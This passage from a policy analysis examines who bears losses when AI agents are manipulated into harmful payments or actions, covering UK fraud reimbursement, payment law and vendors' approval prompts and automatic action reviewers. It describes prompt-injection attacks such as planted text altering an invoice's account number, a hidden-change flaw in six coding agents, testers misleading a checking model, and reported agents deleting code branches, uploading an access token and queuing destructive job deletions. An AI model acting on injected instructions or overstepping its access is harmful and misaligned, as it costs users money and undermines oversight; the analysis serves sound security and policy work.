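| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses reimbursed | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses from scams with payments abroad, which the rule does not cover | £21 million | £60 million |

Total losses within Britain fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The regulator (PSR, 2026) reports a higher reimbursement rate of 88% for the 18 months to March 2026, but this excludes claims that firms judged ineligible.

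Frontier Economics found that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. This fits the incentive explanation, but firms with unusually high rates in one year tend to move back towards the average anyway, and those with weak controls have the easiest improvements to make. Some firms had also only recently begun checking that the name on an account matched the payee. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

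Interviews give more direct evidence of the link. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code said the rule led to a review by its chief executive and was "the main driver behind the investment" in new controls, including machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer checks on incoming money. The firm reported losses about 50% below its forecast. Firms that already reimbursed customers were more likely to say the rule had sped up existing plans.

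Firms added defences that worked without the customer's attention, such as monitoring for accounts that criminals use to collect stolen money. They also added warnings and hired specialists to talk customers out of suspicious payments. Some replaced simple thresholds based on payment size with warnings aimed at particular risks. Firms still relied on customers, but moving the loss gave them a reason to choose more carefully when to interrupt customers.

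The rule also limited firms' ability to avoid liability by warning customers. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care, and complained that this exception was hard to use. One firm, however, rejected more than 25%. If others had done the same, issuing a warning would have been an easy way to avoid paying claims.

Frontier Economics found no evidence that reimbursement made customers careless. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy, and protection cannot make people careless if they do not know they have it. The finding could change once more people know about the policy.

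The new controls cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration, or 60p to 77p for each £1 of fraud prevented. Frontier Economics also made a more cautious estimate of the fraud prevented, adding £18 million for scams that victims had probably not yet reported and subtracting £39 million on the assumption that the rule had caused the whole increase in scams abroad. On that estimate, each £1 prevented cost 85p to £1.08.

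Large firms generally found these costs manageable, but smaller and growing firms found them harder to absorb. At one firm, extra reimbursements came to 2.6% of revenue. Controls also slowed some risky payments, although overall use of the payment system kept growing. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that the rule had driven firms out of the market or kept new ones from entering, but the data cover only the first year. According to PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), a formal consultation on the policy is due in December 2026.

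Many interviewees objected that only payment firms had to pay. Scams that began on online platforms accounted for about 30% of losses, and those that began with calls and texts for another 31%, yet the companies running those services bore none of the cost. An AI vendor whose agent prepared a fraudulent transfer would also bear none of it.

### Who pays when an agent makes a manipulated payment

Existing payment rules mostly depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. The table shows how they would probably apply to a payment made through an agent.

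| Type of payment | If it counts as unauthorised | If it counts as authorised |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer credit card | The customer pays up to $50, and the bank or shop pays the rest | The customer pays, but can dispute goods that did not arrive as agreed |
| US consumer debit card or electronic transfer | The customer pays up to $50 after a prompt report or $500 after a late one, and possibly more after 60 days | The customer pays |
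| US business bank transfer | The bank pays, unless the payment passed an agreed and reasonable security check | The business pays |
| UK bank transfer by a consumer or very small business | The bank usually pays | The two payment firms share the loss if it counts as a scam |

The AI vendor does not appear in the table. Even if courts interpret these rules in customers' favour, the loss would move to banks and shops, which cannot retrain the model or redesign its prompts. Banks and shops could pressure vendors by refusing payments from poorly protected agents, or try to recover their losses in court. A customer could seek compensation from the vendor, but some vendors' terms, including Anthropic's, cap the amount.

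The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover American debit cards and transfers. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that a transfer is presumed authorised if the customer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent did something the customer did not intend. Under credit card rules, authorisation similarly depends on whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority.

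A manipulated payment complicates this because a thief planted the instruction. The customer could argue that the thief initiated the payment and had no authority to do so. The bank could answer that the customer had given the agent access. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) identifies another basis for a customer's claim, which is that Regulation E also makes banks responsible for "incorrect" transfers. It warns that banks may end up covering agents' mistakes without having chosen to.

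The Consumer Bankers Association considers it uncertain how these rules apply to agents. In a November review, Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes for shops, found no guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees Regulation E. Chargeflow also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents. Ferguson warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame, but his remarks did not create a rule.

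Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank's agreement cannot make a consumer bear more of an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows. This protects the consumer's claim against the bank but gives them no claim against the AI vendor.

These consumer protections do not apply in the original invoice case because the money belongs to a company. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted for business transfers, a payment is generally treated as the customer's own if it passes an agreed and reasonable security check. If an employee logged in properly and approved the altered payment, the employer would bear the loss.

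Approving the payment would probably weaken an American customer's claim but could help a British one. If a small British trader approved it because the agent presented a false account number as Contoso's, the trader could argue that a criminal had deceived them into authorising it, which the reimbursement rule covers. If the agent paid without asking, the criminal deceived only the software, and the trader might have to rely on the rules for unauthorised payments.

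### Card networks and insurers

Card networks may settle some of these questions before courts do. Suresh writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that Visa, Mastercard and American Express have all launched frameworks for purchases by agents, but that who bears a disputed loss remains largely undecided. Suresh leads this work at Worldpay, a payment processor with an interest in the answer. In *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), Davis Wright Tremaine expects credit card customers whose agents book the wrong hotel to demand their money back through the card system, leaving banks and shops to deal with the dispute.

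Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to establish what the customer wanted. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes two signed records, one of the customer's instructions and one of the basket's contents. If an attacker changes the order after the customer has signed, the records no longer match and the payment can be stopped.

Signatures help less if the attack comes before the signing. Suppose planted text has led the agent to put the wrong account number in the payment, and the employee signs it. The signature is valid and the money goes to the thief. The employer then has an even harder time arguing that nobody authorised the payment, because the record shows only who signed, as with the digital signatures that Anderson criticised.

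Insurance could spread the losses, but insurers have begun to limit their exposure. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. General liability policies seldom cover stolen money anyway, so a company worried about an altered invoice would need crime or cyber insurance and would have to check whether it covers payments an employee approved.

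An insurance exclusion makes whoever is liable pay for the loss directly, which gives them a stronger reason to prevent it, but it doesn't decide who is liable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) points out that AI companies have no reason to insure against harm to others unless they expect to be liable for it. Compulsory insurance would not solve this, because premiums would reflect only the losses insurers expected to pay.

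### Laws that would move the loss to vendors

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, comes closest to making AI vendors pay by law. It covers software, including AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

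Several of its provisions suit cases where an attacker manipulates an agent into acting. Courts can consider cybersecurity when deciding whether a product was defective. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because an attacker also contributed to the damage, and it cannot exclude liability to the injured person by contract. A court can still reduce compensation if the user was at fault, so vendors would probably continue to cite a user's approval of an action as evidence of carelessness.

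However, the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes purely financial losses, as well as property and data used only for work. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs might have a claim, but the employer who paid the false invoice would not, nor would a consumer whose agent sent their savings to a thief. The directive could therefore give vendors a reason to prevent destructive actions but little reason to prevent fraud.

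In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As of December 2026, it is a discussion draft with no legal force, and its wording may change. The focus on third parties makes economic sense, because buyers have little reason to pay to protect strangers.

Liability to third parties could also protect users indirectly. In the earlier example, the vendor built its defence if it bore more than 37.5% of the losses. If third parties suffered 80% of the harm and the vendor had to compensate them fully, it would build the defence, and users would benefit too. If third parties suffered only 20%, liability to them alone would not be enough to make the vendor build it.

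The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has written a model bill for American states that goes further. It would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer, unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Courts could hold developers, distributors and the companies using the model jointly liable, with shares that depend on how much each contributed to the harm. The bill would also void contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to other businesses, which would protect small companies that build agents on a large company's model.

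One factor courts would consider under this bill is whether the model has mechanisms for human control. A vendor might respond by adding more confirmation prompts, as shops did with card passwords. To prevent this, a court would have to ask whether users could realistically have caught the harmful action, not just whether they had a chance to refuse it.

Lawfare argues more generally that the threat of costly judgments from such lawsuits can push AI companies towards safer practices. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, points out that liability can also discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing them. This side effect is hard to see in payment fraud, because a bank usually learns of fraud when a customer complains. But an AI vendor learns of many weaknesses only by attacking its own product, and a lawyer could later use the results to show that the vendor knew of the danger.

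Liability could also make agents more expensive or less capable. A vendor that had to refund every stolen payment might limit payments to approved accounts or remove the payment feature. Removing it is the right decision if the expected loss exceeds its value. But if courts awarded damages well above the harm an attack caused, vendors would also remove useful features that carry little risk.

Small vendors could suffer most, as some smaller payment firms did in Britain, because they have fewer customers to spread the cost of defence across. A rule that divided losses according to what each company controlled would help those that build on another company's model, though they would still pay for their own mistakes in deciding what the agent could access.

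### Rules about design, disclosure and the interface

Regulators can also require a defence directly, without waiting for someone to lose money. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, does this for products with digital elements. Manufacturers must assess security risks, ship products with secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities, and can face large fines if they don't. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities starts on September 11, 2026, and the main duties start on December 11, 2027.

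The act's duty to set secure defaults could matter a great deal for coding agents, which often preselect the option to trust a folder and leave the user to turn on a sandbox. It could prevent losses that customers would not trace to the vendor, and for which the vendor would therefore not be held liable. But the act does not compensate the victim of a fraudulent payment. Its coverage is also clearer for software that customers install than for assistants that run entirely on a vendor's servers.

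Design duties share a weakness with the American chip card rule, because a vendor can meet the requirement while attackers switch to methods it doesn't cover. The Cyber Resilience Act reduces this problem by setting broad goals and requiring vendors to keep issuing fixes. But broad goals are harder to enforce, because a regulator has to decide what counts as secure enough for a product that no vendor can make completely resistant to prompt injection.

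British experience gives little reason to rely on publishing attack rates alone, although it would be cheaper. The payments regulator began publishing fraud and reimbursement figures for the 14 largest banking groups in October 2023. Frontier Economics found that firms used the data mainly to compare themselves with others. It found no clear evidence that poor results caused customers to leave, and little evidence that publication changed what firms did to prevent fraud.

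Attack success rates for AI agents might have more influence on businesses that compare products before signing a large contract. They would also be harder to interpret than bank fraud figures, which count real losses. A vendor's rate depends on which attacks the testers try and how many attempts they make, so a company that tested thoroughly could look worse than one that barely tested. A regulator could reduce this problem by having outside testers attack every product in the same way.

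*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes regulating what users see and control. It examines 22 systems and identifies six design patterns that regulators could require: visible plans and actions, controls for stopping the agent or taking over, a mode in which the user must watch, rules the user writes, memory the user can edit, and a display of the sandbox and its condition.

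Feng and colleagues argue that a rule about the interface can force changes to the system underneath. A vendor cannot truthfully display a sandbox's condition without having a sandbox and monitoring it. They recommend starting with features like this display because vendors have little commercial reason to add them. Many products already show the agent's plans, but few report whether a sandbox is working.

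Most of the six patterns still depend on the user. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that making users watch does not guarantee that they pay attention, and compare this to making drivers of partly automated cars keep their hands on the wheel. They studied existing designs but did not test whether any reduced successful attacks, and they recommend that regulators measure the effects on users.

Interface rules look most promising where the vendor's software already has the information the user needs. A regulator could require a prompt to name the file that will actually change, or to point out that a supplier's account number is new, and an inspector could check this in minutes. The effect would also depend on the liability rule. If a correctly worded prompt ended the vendor's liability, the vendor would have reason to show as many prompts as possible, but if it still had to pay for attacks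 that users could not reasonably catch, it would have reason to make each prompt useful and to stop the rest of the attacks itself.

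## Do misplaced incentives explain vendors' choices better than other causes?

When British payment firms had to refund more victims of fraud, some invested in new controls, so a company's share of losses can change what it builds. That does not establish why AI vendors rely on their users for defence, because several other causes could have produced the same prompts and settings. Some of these would remain even if vendors paid for every loss.

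### What vendors had chosen by April 2026

Wang and colleagues, who study how people and agents share security decisions, examined 21 agent systems deployed as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They also read 59 academic papers and found five ways users take part in an agent's security.

| Mechanism | What the user does | Systems (of 21) | Papers (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configured limits | Sets which files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 16 | 4 |
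| Approval at run time | Accepts or refuses an action | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | Writes rules for the agent | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels | Marks which data or tools to trust | 0 | 8 |
| Checks against inferred intent | Describes the task, and software compares each action with it | 0 | 5 |

All three common mechanisms require work from the user, although a limit needs no further attention once someone has set it. The only mechanism that requires nothing from the user beyond the task itself appeared in five papers but in no product.

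That last zero was doubtful even at the time. In March, Anthropic had released its action classifier for Claude Code as an optional preview. Anthropic says the classifier must decide whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action relates to the user's goal. OpenAI added a similar reviewer to Codex in late April, and Google had described one for Chrome the previous December. The survey's list of systems that ask for approval doesn't include Chrome's agent, and Wang and colleagues may have left out previews or classified these checks differently. In spring 2026, vendors relied mainly on users and were beginning to automate these checks.

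Wang and colleagues deny that "industry laziness" explains the pattern. They think product teams learned from experience that human participation is more reliable than any automatic substitute. They relied on public documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports, and did not interview the teams. Their account of the teams' motive is therefore inferred from products and public statements, as is the incentive explanation.

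### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Vendors escape the losses | Vendors leave out even cheap protections unless these help sales or reduce losses they expect to bear |
| Only users know what they want | Prompts ask about things only the user knows, and would remain if vendors paid for every loss |
| Product teams do not know the threats | Vendors fix a weakness once someone shows it to them |
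| Vendors race to release products, and buyers cannot see security | Products launch with quick defences, and better ones come later |
| Users want fewer interruptions | Vendors remove prompts whether or not anything replaces them |
| The law asks for human oversight | Prompts are most common where the law applies, and users cannot switch them off |

The use of confirmation prompts is consistent with nearly all of these explanations. Even a vendor that paid for every loss would use some cheap, effective prompts, so the number of products with prompts is weak evidence of motive. Stronger evidence comes from what vendors ask users to confirm and what they do when they could replace the prompts.

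### Only the user knows what the user wants

A request such as "fix this bug" does not specify which files the agent may change or whether it may touch a live system. Only the user knows some of this, so a more capable model cannot supply it. Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents that could ask clarifying questions did up to 74% better at their tasks. They add that a rule such as "read only this folder" needs no interpretation, whereas a model can misjudge what the user meant. An attacker may also be able to fool the model that does the checking.

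This is a good argument for asking users some questions, but a much weaker explanation for how many they get. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's own use of Codex with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, so only three of the 720 actions (0.4%) ended with a question to the user.

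The reviewer may have approved some actions that users would have refused. In separate tests, it failed to stop 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. OpenAI's staff also know more about coding agents than most customers. Even so, it is hard to believe that most of the 720 actions raised a question only the user could answer.

The wording of the prompts also fits the argument poorly. According to Wang and colleagues, most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line. By default, ChatGPT's custom actions and Manus, a general-purpose agent, show little more than a request to allow the action. Prompts that show a plan or the exact changes to a file are less common. In the invoice case, a prompt that shows only an account number makes no use of what the employee knows.

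The argument is much stronger where an action is both consequential and a matter of preference. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that vetoes any action that does not serve the user's stated goal. Chrome's agent still tries to pause before it completes a purchase or sends a message. If a shopper asked for a T-shirt, software can check that buying one serves the goal, but not whether the shopper likes the one it found. Even a fully liable vendor would therefore still have a reason to ask the shopper before buying.

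Wang and colleagues call the agreement among 21 products a "natural experiment" that confirms the value of human participation. This agreement is weak evidence, because vendors would also agree if they copied one another or if they all escaped the same losses. The survey by Wang and colleagues also describes users who face repeated prompts as "OK-button machines", and product teams that learned from experience would presumably have learned this too.

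Their worry about attacks on the checking model has more support. Google and Anthropic try to protect their checking models by not showing them what the agent has read. But OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its checking model into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such a system ever to offer guarantees.

### Did vendors know about the danger?

Large AI vendors know about prompt injection, whereas many XR developers had never heard of the attacks that researchers described to them. Parker, a member of Chrome's security team, calls prompt injection the primary new threat facing all browsing agents, and Google pays up to $20,000 to people who demonstrate a breach of its agent's security boundaries.

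Vendors may still know some dangers better than others. Anthropic tuned its classifier to detect agents that overstep or make honest mistakes, because it had examples of both from internal testing. Its incident log included an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A company that has never seen an agent pay a false invoice has fewer examples to build a defence from.

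The hidden-change flaw in six coding agents is a cleaner test because every vendor knew about it once Wiz had reported it. Three fixed it and Anthropic rejected the report. The Next Web's *One symlink trick breaks 6 top AI coding agents* reports that the other two, Augment and Windsurf, called the flaw critical but had not released a fix. By publication, 134 days had passed since Augment acknowledged the report, longer than any of the three fixes took, so ignorance of the flaw cannot explain the delay.

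An incentive that all six vendors share also cannot explain on its own why they responded differently. In the earlier model, the vendor's defence prevented $8 of losses per user. A vendor that bears 40% of losses gains $3.20 per user from the defence, so it builds it if the cost is $3 but not if the cost is $3.50. When incentives are weak, small differences in engineering cost or in a team's priorities can determine whether a vendor builds the defence.

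The vendors' incentives may also have differed. Google and Amazon have many large business customers who ask about security, and both fixed the flaw. But Cursor, a much smaller company, fixed it too. With only six vendors, some trait could separate those that fixed the flaw from the rest by chance alone. Procedure may have mattered as well, since Anthropic later said one of its replies had been automatic.

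### The race to release, and users' impatience

Confirmation prompts suit a company that wants to release a product early and secure it later, an approach Anderson described. They are quick to build and work for any action without the vendor having to predict what could go wrong. Since customers cannot easily see which agent resists attacks, the vendor loses few sales by delaying security work.

Google's browser agent fits this account in part. The design Parker describes keeps two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Google first built a simpler version with a single list, partly to learn how the limits affected users' work. However, Google announced the model that vetoes actions before it released the agent widely, so competition did not push every serious defence into a later version.

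A race between vendors is also a kind of misplaced incentive, but its remedy may differ from the remedy for escaping losses. A vendor that escapes losses will change course if it has to pay them, while one that fears its rivals may welcome a safety rule that binds everyone, whatever its own liability.

Users' impatience with permission prompts is easier to document than misplaced incentives. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either run the agent with its prompts switched off or told it to stop asking about shell commands. The share of users with a rule that lets some commands run without approval was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The payroll company Gusto, a customer, adopted automatic review because constant prompts were driving its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

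Vendors have responded by making prompts easy to avoid. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, announced two settings for this in its Copilot agent in VS Code. One bypasses approvals, and the other, Autopilot, lets agents approve their own actions and work until the task is done. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* cautions that Autopilot skips confirmation even for potentially destructive actions, and says users see a warning the first time they select it. The user then makes one decision at the start instead of many later, and knows less about what the agent will do when making it. Products also make it easier to loosen controls than to tighten them. In Wang and colleagues' survey, only two systems let users narrow permissions they had widened.

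Users' impatience with approval prompts cannot explain why vendors adopted them. It explains why vendors later removed them, but not why some replaced them with a model that checks actions. Such a model costs money every time it is used, whereas a switch that turns prompts off costs almost nothing to run.

### Does the law require a human in the loop?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively during use. They must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A vendor subject to these requirements might well add a confirmation prompt to comply.

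Most of the products discussed here fall outside the article. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is on a list that includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Writing code, browsing the web and paying invoices are not on that list. The same agent could fall under the article if a company used it to choose whom to hire. But a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties itself, which gives the original vendor a further reason to leave such uses out of the system's stated purpose.

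The timing doesn't fit either, because under the Act's original timetable the duties for high-risk systems would start in August 2026 at the earliest, months after Wang and colleagues found approval prompts in 15 products. Vendors may have prepared early, but Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, not approval of each action. Its closest equivalent to a confirmation prompt applies to remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Anthropic later made automatic review the default without announcing any exception for Europe.

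Payment law is a more plausible legal cause of some prompts. European rules generally require payers to authenticate online payments after seeing the amount and the payee. But the duty to enforce this falls on payment firms, and it doesn't apply to agents that edit files.

### Why did vendors automate approval in 2026?

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing prompts "purposefully conservative" and offered team customers an opt-in classifier, warning that it might slightly increase their costs. Five months later, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the classifier and made it the default on individual and team plans. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirms that this change took effect on August 14. Business customers on other plans had more time to review the change, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists automatic review as the starting mode for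 their interactive terminal and VS Code sessions too. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans.

Other vendors have moved in the same direction without going as far. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that low-risk actions should be frictionless and riskier ones should stop for review. Yet in September, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, still advised users to start with manual approval for most tasks, and users of the desktop app had to enable automatic review in the settings. Microsoft offers a model-based risk check called "Assisted permissions" and tells users that it does not replace their judgement. According to Google Cloud, Google's check is built into Chrome's auto browse feature but works alongside confirmation prompts.

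In its strongest form, the incentive explanation is that a vendor with no share of the losses spends as little as it can. Anthropic's behaviour contradicts this. It paid for a classifier to protect customers who had switched their prompts off, although no new liability law had forced it to and its announcement did not offer to cover any losses. A vendor that wanted only to avoid blame would have had no reason to worry about these customers, since they had plainly accepted the risk.

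A more careful version allows for sales. Let *b* be the yearly profit per user that a defence brings in by making the product more attractive. With the earlier $3 defence, which prevents $8 of losses, a vendor with liability share *s* now builds it if

8*s* + *b* > 3.

At a share of 0.2, *b* has to exceed $1.40, or about 0.6% of the yearly price of a $20-a-month subscription. The defence would pay for itself if it led six more customers in every thousand to stay, ignoring the cost of serving them. Even a vendor with no liability would need only about 13 in every thousand.

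Anthropic's stated reasons for automatic review suggest that *b* is well above zero. It presents the feature as a safety improvement, but also as a way to leave its newest models working for hours. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs agents overnight and has finished code ready to review by morning. An agent that stops every few minutes for permission cannot do that, and customers who pay by usage buy more when it keeps going. Trębacz and colleagues complain that manual approval greatly reduces productivity, and report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with automatic review.

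The cost of the defence may have fallen too. OpenAI found that more powerful models are better at spotting risk and working out what the user intended. If the same protection cost $1.50 per user, a vendor with a share of 0.2 would build it to save $1.60 in losses, even without any gain in sales. Public evidence can't separate the effects of cheaper technology and higher demand, since both changed at about the same time.

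Both companies also had a reason that has little to do with customers: their own staff use the agents. In one case at Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train models. When an agent damages its maker's systems, the maker bears the whole loss, so its liability share is 1. Once the maker has developed a classifier to protect itself, extending it to customers mainly takes computing time. OpenAI also tested its reviewer internally before release, and most of its staff's desktop use of Codex now goes through the reviewer.

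This suggests that vendors will defend best against harms they suffer themselves, such as deleted code and leaked passwords, and less well against harms that mostly affect customers, such as invoice fraud. There is little evidence for the second part of this prediction. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer stopped 99.3% of injection attempts to run hostile code or send data out, a better result than it achieved on agents that overstepped. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowered the figure to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. None of these categories is payment fraud, so the figures don't measure how well the reviewer stops it.

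Reputation is harder to assess. Anthropic published a comparison in which its agent resisted attacks better than OpenAI's, presumably because it expected buyers to care, but this doesn't show how buyers behave. The launch announcement in March had led with longer tasks and fewer interruptions, which customers can notice for themselves.

### What sales do not reward

If convenience pays for automatic review, vendors will also adjust it for convenience. When Anthropic added a second stage to its classifier, it accepted more missed oversteps (17%, up from 6.6%) in return for fewer false alarms (0.4%, down from 8.5%). Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 checked actions are dangerous and that each false alarm costs the user 30 seconds, at $50 an hour. The second stage then:

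- avoids about 809 false alarms, which saves roughly $337 of users' time;
- lets through about one more dangerous action.

The second stage is worth having if a dangerous action costs less than about $324 on average. But a vendor that gains the full value of the saved time through sales, and bears only a fifth of the losses, would want it at any average cost below about $1,620. If the average cost is between those two figures, the vendor's best setting is too permissive for everyone else. Anthropic does not say that it chose the setting this way, and the miss rates come from only 52 cases. But the example shows that a vendor can replace the user's approval with an automatic check and still have the wrong incentives when deciding how strict to make it.

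The pressure to sell also does little to improve the prompts that remain, such as those that named the wrong file. Uncertainty about what the user wanted does not explain that error. Nor does users' impatience, since a wrong file name is no quicker to read than a right one. A vendor that paid for the resulting losses would have had a stronger reason to look for such errors before outsiders reported them. Still, three vendors corrected the flaw without any change in liability, so a public report can sometimes be enough to get a flaw fixed.

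The incentive explanation fits the terms of service best. Anthropic's subscribers are responsible even for actions that the classifier approved without asking them, and legal habit is the only rival explanation that gives a reason for this. In the earlier example, refunding the losses that got past the defence would cost the vendor only $2 per user a year. Anthropic could have a respectable reason to refuse, since some customers would take less care over what an agent can reach if their losses were refunded. But it could limit refunds to customers who kept the classifier on and gave the agent only the access its task needed.
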